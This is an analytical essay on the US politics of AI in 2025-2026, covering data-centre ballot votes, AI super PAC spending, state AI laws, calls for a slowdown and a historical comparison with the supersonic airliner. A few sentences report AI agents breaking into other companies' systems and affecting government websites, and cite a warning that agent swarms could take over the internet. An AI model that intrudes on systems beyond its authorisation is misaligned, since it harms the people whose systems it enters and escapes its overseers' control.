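CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most of those Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure lets a Republican block a data centre without helping a Democrat, but a congressional election bundles the issue with everything else, which mattered more to most of these voters.

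CBS News also found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but this would be true even if the issue changed no votes, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, CBS News' figures would put 87 Democrats and 62 Republicans against a local data centre. If everyone voted for their own party, 58% of those opponents would vote Democratic. The same problem affects the network's finding that people in Ohio who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown (CBS News, 2026).

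### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides in the race. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

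Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all congressional primaries.

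Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores's loss is almost no evidence of how many voters wanted AI safeguards, because those who did could choose either of the top two candidates. He lost even though the safety side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one, but this doesn't show that the advertisements against him worked. He might have lost without them, because Lasher may have been the stronger candidate for reasons unrelated to AI, and heavy spending by technology donors on both sides may have put some people off.

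Leading the Future got a legislator it disliked out of the race, but the winner had made some of the same promises. The $8 million may have been worth spending as a warning to other politicians, but it looks poorly spent if the goal was to elect someone who would leave AI companies alone. Both leading candidates thought AI safety was worth campaigning on, which is perhaps the most informative fact about the primary, although what appeals to Democratic primary voters in New York may not appeal to other voters.

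### South Carolina and the other competitive seats

In November's competitive races, the industry spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Molly White, who tracks technology money in American politics, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party (White, *Election results*).

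That record combines spending by two industries with different aims. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, and AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest loss was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million. That was most of the $74.7 million the two industries spent on losing sides in competitive races. Brown's victory may be evidence of how voters view data centres, but it wasn't a defeat for AI industry spending.

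AI groups spent money in nine of the twelve races. White's figures for that money alone look like this:

| Race | Main AI spender | Position in the race | Amount | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | For the Republican | Nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Just over $1 million | Lost |
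| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | $81,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | For the Republican, in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | For the Republican, in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
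| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | Against the Republican | $612,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For the Republican, in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against the Republican | $600,000 | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. White's figure for South Carolina is lower than Stan's, but the difference is too small to matter here. The table leaves out a super PAC, funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire to campaign mainly on AI regulation, that spent $977,000 supporting the Democrat in the Colorado primary.

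The candidates AI groups favoured lost six of the nine races and won two, and in North Carolina the groups were on opposite sides. The results had little to do with what each group wanted from AI policy, and are what one would expect if AI money had made no difference. Democrats won eight of the nine races, so in those races groups that supported a Republican lost and groups that opposed one won, whether they favoured light or strict rules. The exception was Nebraska, where the Republican senator Pete Ricketts held off an independent.

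Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge, who analysed federal records before the election, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become and were avoiding attention. They may also have been buying goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway. Either way, a high win rate in safe seats isn't evidence that the spending helped candidates win.

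### How the industry read the results

Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts ten wins for Fairshake in eighteen competitive races, including primaries. White accuses both the cryptocurrency and AI industries of overstating their success, but a cryptocurrency group's 86 wins shouldn't count as evidence about AI.

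The AI industry has no single interpretation of the election because it funded both sides. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That describes South Carolina better than Alabama, where Public First's candidate lost. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either camp lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He might have meant that advertising couldn't change people's minds about AI, or that the spending had become a liability.

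No one in these accounts seems to have claimed that voters wanted AI to go faster. The industry could more plausibly argue that AI hardly mattered to the result, and the polls in which 1% or 3% of respondents named it as their main concern give this some support.

### A bad year for Republicans

Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century, according to an Economist report that Xu and colleagues cite. Most candidates with AI backing in competitive races were Republicans, so they probably shared in the party's losses.

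The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, found Democrats ahead by 53% to 44% in the vote for the House. Trump's approval was 38%, and 60% disapproved. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him.

A rough calculation suggests that single-issue voters can't explain all of that lead. If the 3% who named data centres as their top issue had all switched from the Republicans to the Democrats for that reason, they would account for six of the nine points, and Democrats would still have led by 50% to 47% without them switching. The true number who switched must be much smaller. Voters for whom data centres were a secondary reason could add to the effect, but they had other reasons too.

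The best place to look for voters who punished Trump for pressing ahead with AI is among his former supporters. Navigator Research found that about 6% of midterm voters had chosen Trump in 2024 and a Democrat in 2026. Xu and colleagues found that 67% of these defectors put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues. When Navigator asked voters what message they were sending, 27% called for change and 24% gave an answer opposing Trump. Some of the calls for change may have included AI, but knowing would require reading the individual answers.

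In a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats led by 21 points on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). That lead doesn't stand out from their leads on other issues. In NBC's exit polls, voters preferred Democrats on nearly all issues (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). In Navigator's survey, Democrats led Republicans by 20 points on who was seen as more focused on inflation, and by 21 on healthcare. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

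Several prominent winners campaigned against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on the issue took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

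Evidence from advertising points the other way. Britschgi cites an analysis that found that Democrats who led their advertisements with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. He thinks this may be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, making it hard for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult seats were more willing to try a new message. Either explanation could hide a real benefit, so this evidence is about as weak as the list of winning governors.

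Abbott's defeat is a poor test for another reason. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, noted at the Newsweek webinar that Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Abbott may have changed his mind too late for voters to believe him, but the simplest explanation is that he was a Republican and Shapiro was a Democrat.

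Comparing counties would give better evidence. If data centres changed how people voted, the swing towards Democrats since 2024 should have been larger in counties where a company had proposed one than in similar counties where nobody had. Without that comparison, the national swing could explain nearly all of how candidates did, including those backed by AI money.

The Democratic wave can't explain the public hostility to data centres, though. In ballot measures, voters rejected data centres by margins far larger than the Democrats' national lead, and they did so in Republican areas as well as Democratic ones.

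### A town's data centre and the country's lead

Most of people's reasons for objecting to data centres would apply even if the buildings ran no AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of respondents were most worried about higher electricity bills, 15% about harms from AI, 15% about strain on the power grid and 13% about water use. The University of Houston found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their own bill. In Cygnal's focus groups, people described the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Lundry thinks the 2026 election was about affordability, and that a data centre was the one part of the problem people could see and vote down.

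That may go slightly too far. AI harms tied for second place in TrueDot's list, and 28% of its respondents said politicians who don't listen had affected their vote, while 23% mentioned the data centres themselves. Persily also thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centres. Someone who fears for their job may find it easier to complain about a data centre's water use. Still, these concerns are reasons to want cheaper power, more say over local planning or protection at work, and only some of them are reasons to want less capable AI.

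The clearest evidence that location affects opinion on data centres comes from a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state as a whole, while opinion on building them nationally split evenly, 40% to 40%. These voters would probably have rejected a local project by a wide margin.

A town that refuses a data centre keeps its quiet and its water, and gives up very little of the national lead in AI because the company can build elsewhere. The ballot measures didn't require voters to accept a possible loss to China, which would be the main argument against a presidential cap on frontier AI. In polls that mention China, support for limits falls when people consider that loss.

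If enough towns refuse data centers, companies will find it harder to build the computing power that frontier AI needs, and the country might still slow down without any politician having chosen it. Voters who like their own town's ban might then blame the president for losing ground to China, or they might not notice or mind. An accidental slowdown would not show how voters would judge a leader who announced one.

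Trump's easiest response to these votes would be to keep the pledge and change where and how data centres are built. He could require technology companies to pay for their own power, let towns veto new projects, and steer those projects towards places that want them. Mamo says such places exist, which is partly why he opposes a national ban on building data centres. This policy would address most of the complaints voters gave in 2026 while letting American companies continue to train larger models.

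## Policy decisions on which voters, industry and security officials differed

A decision to sign, veto or amend a particular law is easier to interpret than an election, especially when voters, companies and security officials want different things. But a leader who does what most voters want may still have another reason for doing it.

### State laws and the campaign to override them

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it. Support was 28% in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described it much less favorably. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it.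 Elon Musk supported it, Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people used a system in a risky setting. These may have been his real reasons, since a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The veto did not visibly hurt him politically. Term limits already prevented him from running for governor again, and the gap between 28% and 70% suggests that few Californians had a firm opinion of the bill.

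The Senate sided with voters the following summer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and the Trump administration wanted the ban. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters opposed it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

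That count exaggerates how many senators agreed with the public. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had already decided the outcome by abandoning a compromise she had just reached with him. Child-safety groups had lobbied against the ban, as had Tennessee musicians who feared AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it too. The result matched what most voters wanted, but it also suited many powerful officials who wanted to keep the right to make their own laws.

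New York enacted an AI safety law in 2025, but in a weaker form than its legislature had passed. The legislature approved the RAISE Act in June, and supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite it. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and presented the two laws as a common standard for the country. Her version still required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

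The public got an AI safety law, but industry got the provision that came closest to restraining AI development removed. New York Governor Kathy Hochul suffered no obvious political damage from the changes. When the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, opponents spent millions of dollars on ads against him.

Just over a week before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. By then Congress had twice refused to pass its own ban on such laws. In March 2026 the White House released a national policy framework. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* describes it as focused on overriding state rules, with some federal measures to protect children. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies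 got less than they had asked Congress for. But even after the 99–1 vote, Trump could pursue much the same aim without Congress's approval.

### The call to slow down

In these disputes, most large AI companies wanted lighter rules than the public did. In September 2026, several of their leaders asked for something closer to what the public wanted, and the president refused.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on 12 September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He thought one company acting alone would not be enough, and wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and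 negotiate with countries such as China. The four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The public leaned the same way. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The 55% is a fairly modest majority, lower than the 64% who told AP-NORC that month that AI was developing too fast.

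Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown, according to Kyle Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026).

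China was only one of Trump's reasons for opposing a slower pace. He also called the warnings a hoax and told a conference that robots were not going to take over the world. A president who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down, even without a rival. His leadership pledge may have made retreat harder, but his behaviour isn't evidence of how much, because he doesn't seem to have wanted to retreat.

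Trump would have had an unusually good excuse to slow AI, because the people building the systems were warning about them. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, similar new information backed by experts made retreat popular. Trump also had the reputation for toughness that helps a leader make concessions. If the experiments are any guide, he could have slowed AI with less political damage than almost any other president.

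His party was not united behind him. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, ruled out a moratorium but said the federal government needed to play a much bigger role. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its systems hacked another AI company. Democrats called for stronger action, and Barack Obama encouraged potential presidential candidates to develop a clear plan for AI.

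Congress did not act either, though its inaction may have had little to do with AI. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed out that Congress had failed to pass a budget and asked why anyone expected it to deal with AI. Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said Congress never does anything before "a holy heck moment". A bipartisan bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly, even though it raised no concerns about a race with China.

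### What the White House accepted instead

On 29 September Trump met technology executives and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They also promised to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

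Amodei had asked for outside scrutiny, industry-wide regulation, international agreement and slower progress. The Accord provided for voluntary outside scrutiny, vaguely mentioned future laws, and set no limit on how fast companies could build more capable systems. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

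Public opinion probably had some influence on this outcome. Trump had dismissed the warnings in mid-September, but at the end of the month he stood on the White House driveway with the heads of the companies and answered questions about AI safety for half an hour. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a reporter asked whether his support for data centres would hurt Republicans. But the administration also had to respond to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a president might have wanted some assurance about those incidents even if he cared nothing for polls.

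The Accord let Trump claim to have dealt with safety without breaking his promise to win the AI race. It also shifted some of the blame for any later accident to the companies, which had publicly promised to police themselves.

By December the companies' leaders were asking for more. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes their statements of 30 November. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. He also wanted government to have power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

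The waiting period would slow AI development without pausing it. Suppose a company takes 180 days to get from one generation of models to the next, and can't begin the next without the help of the last. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, making progress a quarter to a third slower. The real effect would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with older models during the wait. The power to block training would matter more, because a government could use it to stop a system altogether.

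VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law and there was little enforcement of any kind.

### A divided industry

The most prominent companies and their staff wanted very different things, so anyone who explains these decisions by saying that industry got its way has to specify which part.

| Who | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the improvement of models, with legal powers to enforce it |
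| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A global pact to keep humans in control of AI |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No slowdown, because the risks are overblown |
| Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | Stop training more powerful models |

Huang's position fits his company's interests, because Nvidia sells many of the chips that AI companies train on. A slowdown could reduce how many Nvidia chips the leading laboratories buy without changing their ranking. Trump made his "hoax" remark in a call with Huang, so Trump was at least hearing from the part of the industry that agreed with him.

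Donations don't explain Trump's choice very well. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. If that money had made Trump do what Brockman's company, OpenAI, wanted on AI, he should have been more receptive when it asked for limits. The money may have bought access, or support for the lighter rules that OpenAI wanted in 2025. Neither would help with a request that Trump disliked.

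Employees spoke most about the danger but had the least formal power. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Staff can slow a company by complaining, refusing or resigning, but a president deciding whether to sign a law has no particular reason to fear them.

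Investors put conflicting pressures on AI companies. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market listing so the company could make safety decisions with confidence, while OpenAI reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors who commit this much money expect rapid growth. They would fear an industry-wide slowdown less than one that applied only to the company they had backed.

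In September, Sacks replied to the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and stop pretending that they needed permission. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can do this to some extent. The main difficulty is that each company that waits risks losing customers and staff to those that don't, so even if all of them preferred a general slowdown, each might be unwilling to slow down much alone. Amodei answered in November that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

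Sacks also accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and start-ups can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and half at one earning $20 million.

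Whether start-ups would have to pay depends on whom the rules cover. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern about fixed thresholds is reasonable, because if the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $16 million today would cost $1 million in eight years, and many small firms could afford it. Legislators can avoid covering those firms by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does for its main requirements.

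The charge fits some of Amodei's November proposals better than others. An audit costs a small company proportionally more, but a ban on using the newest model to build the next one mainly hurts companies that have such models, including his own. The objection to covering small firms also conflicts with Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left small models out, and a legislator who accepted both would find it hard to write any safety law.

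Not everyone who is suspicious of Amodei's motives opposes regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. Unlike Sacks, he thinks an unregulated race for market share would lead to the worst results. He therefore doubts that the industry should police itself, which is roughly what the Accord arranged.

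The companies were also poor messengers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that legislators in both parties were losing patience with AI leaders who promised prosperity and warned of disaster, sometimes in the same appearance. Officials were angry that Amodei had attended the September meeting without mentioning that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The company's draft bill then proposed overriding state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed unless strict federal rules replaced them, and one of its officials had to back away from parts of the text.

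In Kreps and colleagues' work on treaties, an endorsement helps when it comes from someone other politicians trust. A chief executive who stands to gain from the rules, and whom senators from both parties find exasperating, has much less of that trust than Sam Nunn had. That may be why agreement among the heads of the leading laboratories changed so few votes, even though it looked like a turning point in September.

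### What security officials wanted

Politicians usually cite national security when they argue against slowing AI. But in September 2026 the public argument came mainly from Trump, Johnson and the president's advisers, while generals and intelligence chiefs were much less prominent.

Defence officials had helped establish the idea of an AI race years earlier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports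 of chip-making equipment. Officials in the Biden administration then limited China's access to advanced chips, partly because some thought the first country to build AI as capable as a person would gain a lasting advantage.

A security official can want to hold China back and also want American companies to be careful, so support for restricting China doesn't show what officials think about slowing American development. Legislators who focus on China have often favored holding it back. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, objected in 2025 when the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips there. Senator Josh Hawley has pushed to separate the United States more sharply from China's AI industry, while also demanding strict rules for American companies.

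McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks every other security priority depends on keeping the lead over China. He also thinks that denying China American chips, equipment and models would give the United States enough of a lead to regulate at home. He believes neither a regime with almost no federal rules nor a "draconian pause" can survive politically. Security experts who agree with him would support safety tests and probably oppose a long halt.

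A few former officials have gone further. Mike Mullen, once the country's most senior military officer, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Their signatures show that people with careers in security don't always support racing to develop AI, but they are weaker evidence about serving officials, who have budgets to defend and can't speak as freely.

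According to Garekar, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because it had no law written for AI safety. The administration refused to slow AI in general, but it was willing to stop two models over a specific danger. Security officials might accept a good deal of restraint in response to a weapon-like capability without ever supporting a limit on AI progress.

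### How companies used the race argument

Companies have invoked China to support many policy positions, some of which contradict each other. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. In comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, linking it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

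These examples come from Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its article shows that companies often made the argument and found it convenient, but not that officials would have chosen differently without it. Some of the people who made the argument surely believed it. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war", also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which warned that an all-out American attempt to build superintelligence could provoke sabotage by rivals.

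By September 2026, the argument that China was the reason to build AI faster no longer depended on the companies that had spread it. OpenAI had made that argument to the government, but when Altman supported a slower pace, Trump and Johnson cited China as the reason to refuse. Companies can help create a leadership pledge but may be unable to release a president from it. Weakening the pledge would take someone whose views on China carry more weight than a technology executive's, such as a defence secretary or a well-known Senate hawk.

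### Do elites outweigh voters?

The best-known evidence that they do is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 poll questions about proposed changes in national policy from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile, and calculated whether 43 major interest groups leaned for or against the change.

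Gilens and Page found that the opinions of middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone, but had almost no influence once the statistical model also included the opinions of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of a policy change rose from 18% to 45%. The same rise among middle-income people left the chance at about 30%. Interest groups also had a substantial effect, and business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups.

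Critics object mainly to how the model separates the influence of two groups that usually agree. Across the questions, the opinions of middle-income and affluent people had a correlation of 0.78. The estimates of each group's influence therefore depend on the minority of cases in which the groups differ, and small errors in measuring either group's opinions can cause its influence to be attributed to the other. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which the model badly underestimated the influence of middle-income people.

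J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle-income group on 47%, a difference of about 11 decisions that could easily be due to chance. This is a good reason to doubt that middle-income people have no influence, but it doesn't fully answer Gilens and Page, because counting majorities treats 51% and 90% support the same.

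The findings also apply less neatly to AI than people who cite them might assume. The "elites" in the main analysis were survey respondents with household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars, a group that includes many professionals but few generals or heads of AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg find that high-status people put less weight on AI safety, which suggests that this group may lean against strict rules, but only slightly. A measure of net interest-group support would have been near zero in autumn 2026, when Nvidia and Anthropic took opposite sides.

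Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time. Much of the apparent overruling of voters by elites on AI may therefore reflect the ordinary difficulty of getting Congress to act. Gilens and Page also waited four years before counting a proposal as a failure, so by their standard nobody could count the slowdown proposals of September 2026 as failures until September 2030.

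### When public opinion prevailed

The public's clearest victory was the removal of the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, which left existing law unchanged. Opponents of the ban needed only a few Republican senators to defect. Supporters of a slowdown need the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a new law, or a president willing to act alone. A majority of the same size therefore helps people trying to block a law much more than people trying to pass one.

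Voters have also had some success where the harm shows up in their monthly electricity bills. While Johnson was telling companies to look after frontier safety themselves, his party's leaders scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act for mid-September, in the House's last week of business before the election. The Act concerns who pays for the power lines and substations that data centres need, and a House committee had approved it by 52 to 0. Kyle Saunders points out that it would only require regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost. Even so, none of the slowdown proposals got a place on the calendar that week.

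On frontier AI, public opinion has mostly affected how leaders present their decisions and how mild a safety measure they can adopt without angering voters. Newsom followed his veto with a narrower law, Hochul signed a weakened one, and Trump shifted from talk of a "hoax" to an accord. Each leader gave worried voters something but avoided the provision that would have let anyone stop a dangerous model. No organised group of officials with a veto of their own insisted on the stronger version in these cases, whereas the governors and attorneys general had done so over state laws.

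So far Trump has been able to resist a slowdown without rejecting any particular law, but the new Congress could change that. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that members of the new Congress want much heavier regulation of AI but that a bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. If Congress sends him a bill, he will have to sign or veto it in public, which voters will notice much more easily than a bill that never reached a vote.

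## Two earlier cases: the American supersonic airliner and the nuclear freeze

In March 1971, Congress cancelled a supersonic airliner that three presidents had promised would keep the United States ahead in aviation. In 1982, voters in nine states endorsed a halt to the nuclear arms race while the president was expanding the country's arsenal. We don't yet know how much Trump's refusal to slow AI will hurt him with voters, but these disputes ended decades ago, so we can see how the politicians involved did in the next election.

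### A promise to beat Concorde

The supersonic transport, or SST, was a government-funded project to build a passenger jet that could fly faster than sound. President Kennedy announced it on 5 June 1963, a day after Pan American Airlines ordered six Concordes, supersonic jets that Britain and France were developing. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the project, quotes his call for the effort needed "to maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft".

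Much of the political case for the American supersonic airliner rested on the threat from Concorde. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned Kennedy that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and that a president might someday fly in a foreign plane. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the CIA expected Concorde to run late and doubted that it would make money. In January 1966 a Pentagon economist, Stephen Enke, went to Paris and London to explore slowing both programmes in proportion. News of the talks leaked to the British press, and the aviation agency responded by stressing how well Concorde was doing, because the foreign threat was its best argument for the American plane.

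Kennedy told Congress that three dangers could justify changing or ending the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and too much disturbance from sonic booms, the explosive noise that people on the ground hear along a supersonic aircraft's path. By 1969, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, all three had occurred. Dropping a pledge with published exit conditions should do a president little political harm, because he can say that he is following the original plan. Richard Nixon also had new information from two reviews he had ordered. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended that the government withdraw its support.

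Those were nearly ideal conditions for backing down, judging by the experiments in which a president cites new information. Nixon went ahead anyway in September 1969, saying he wanted the country to continue to lead the world in air transport, and his administration tried to keep the reviews secret. He may have felt bound by the promise. But American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* reports that he also said he was convinced the technical problems would be solved, so perhaps he disagreed with his advisers.

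### Noise, money and the votes in Congress

In 1964 the aviation agency tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. In a city of 300,000, the other 27% would come to about 80,000 people. More than 15,000 residents complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

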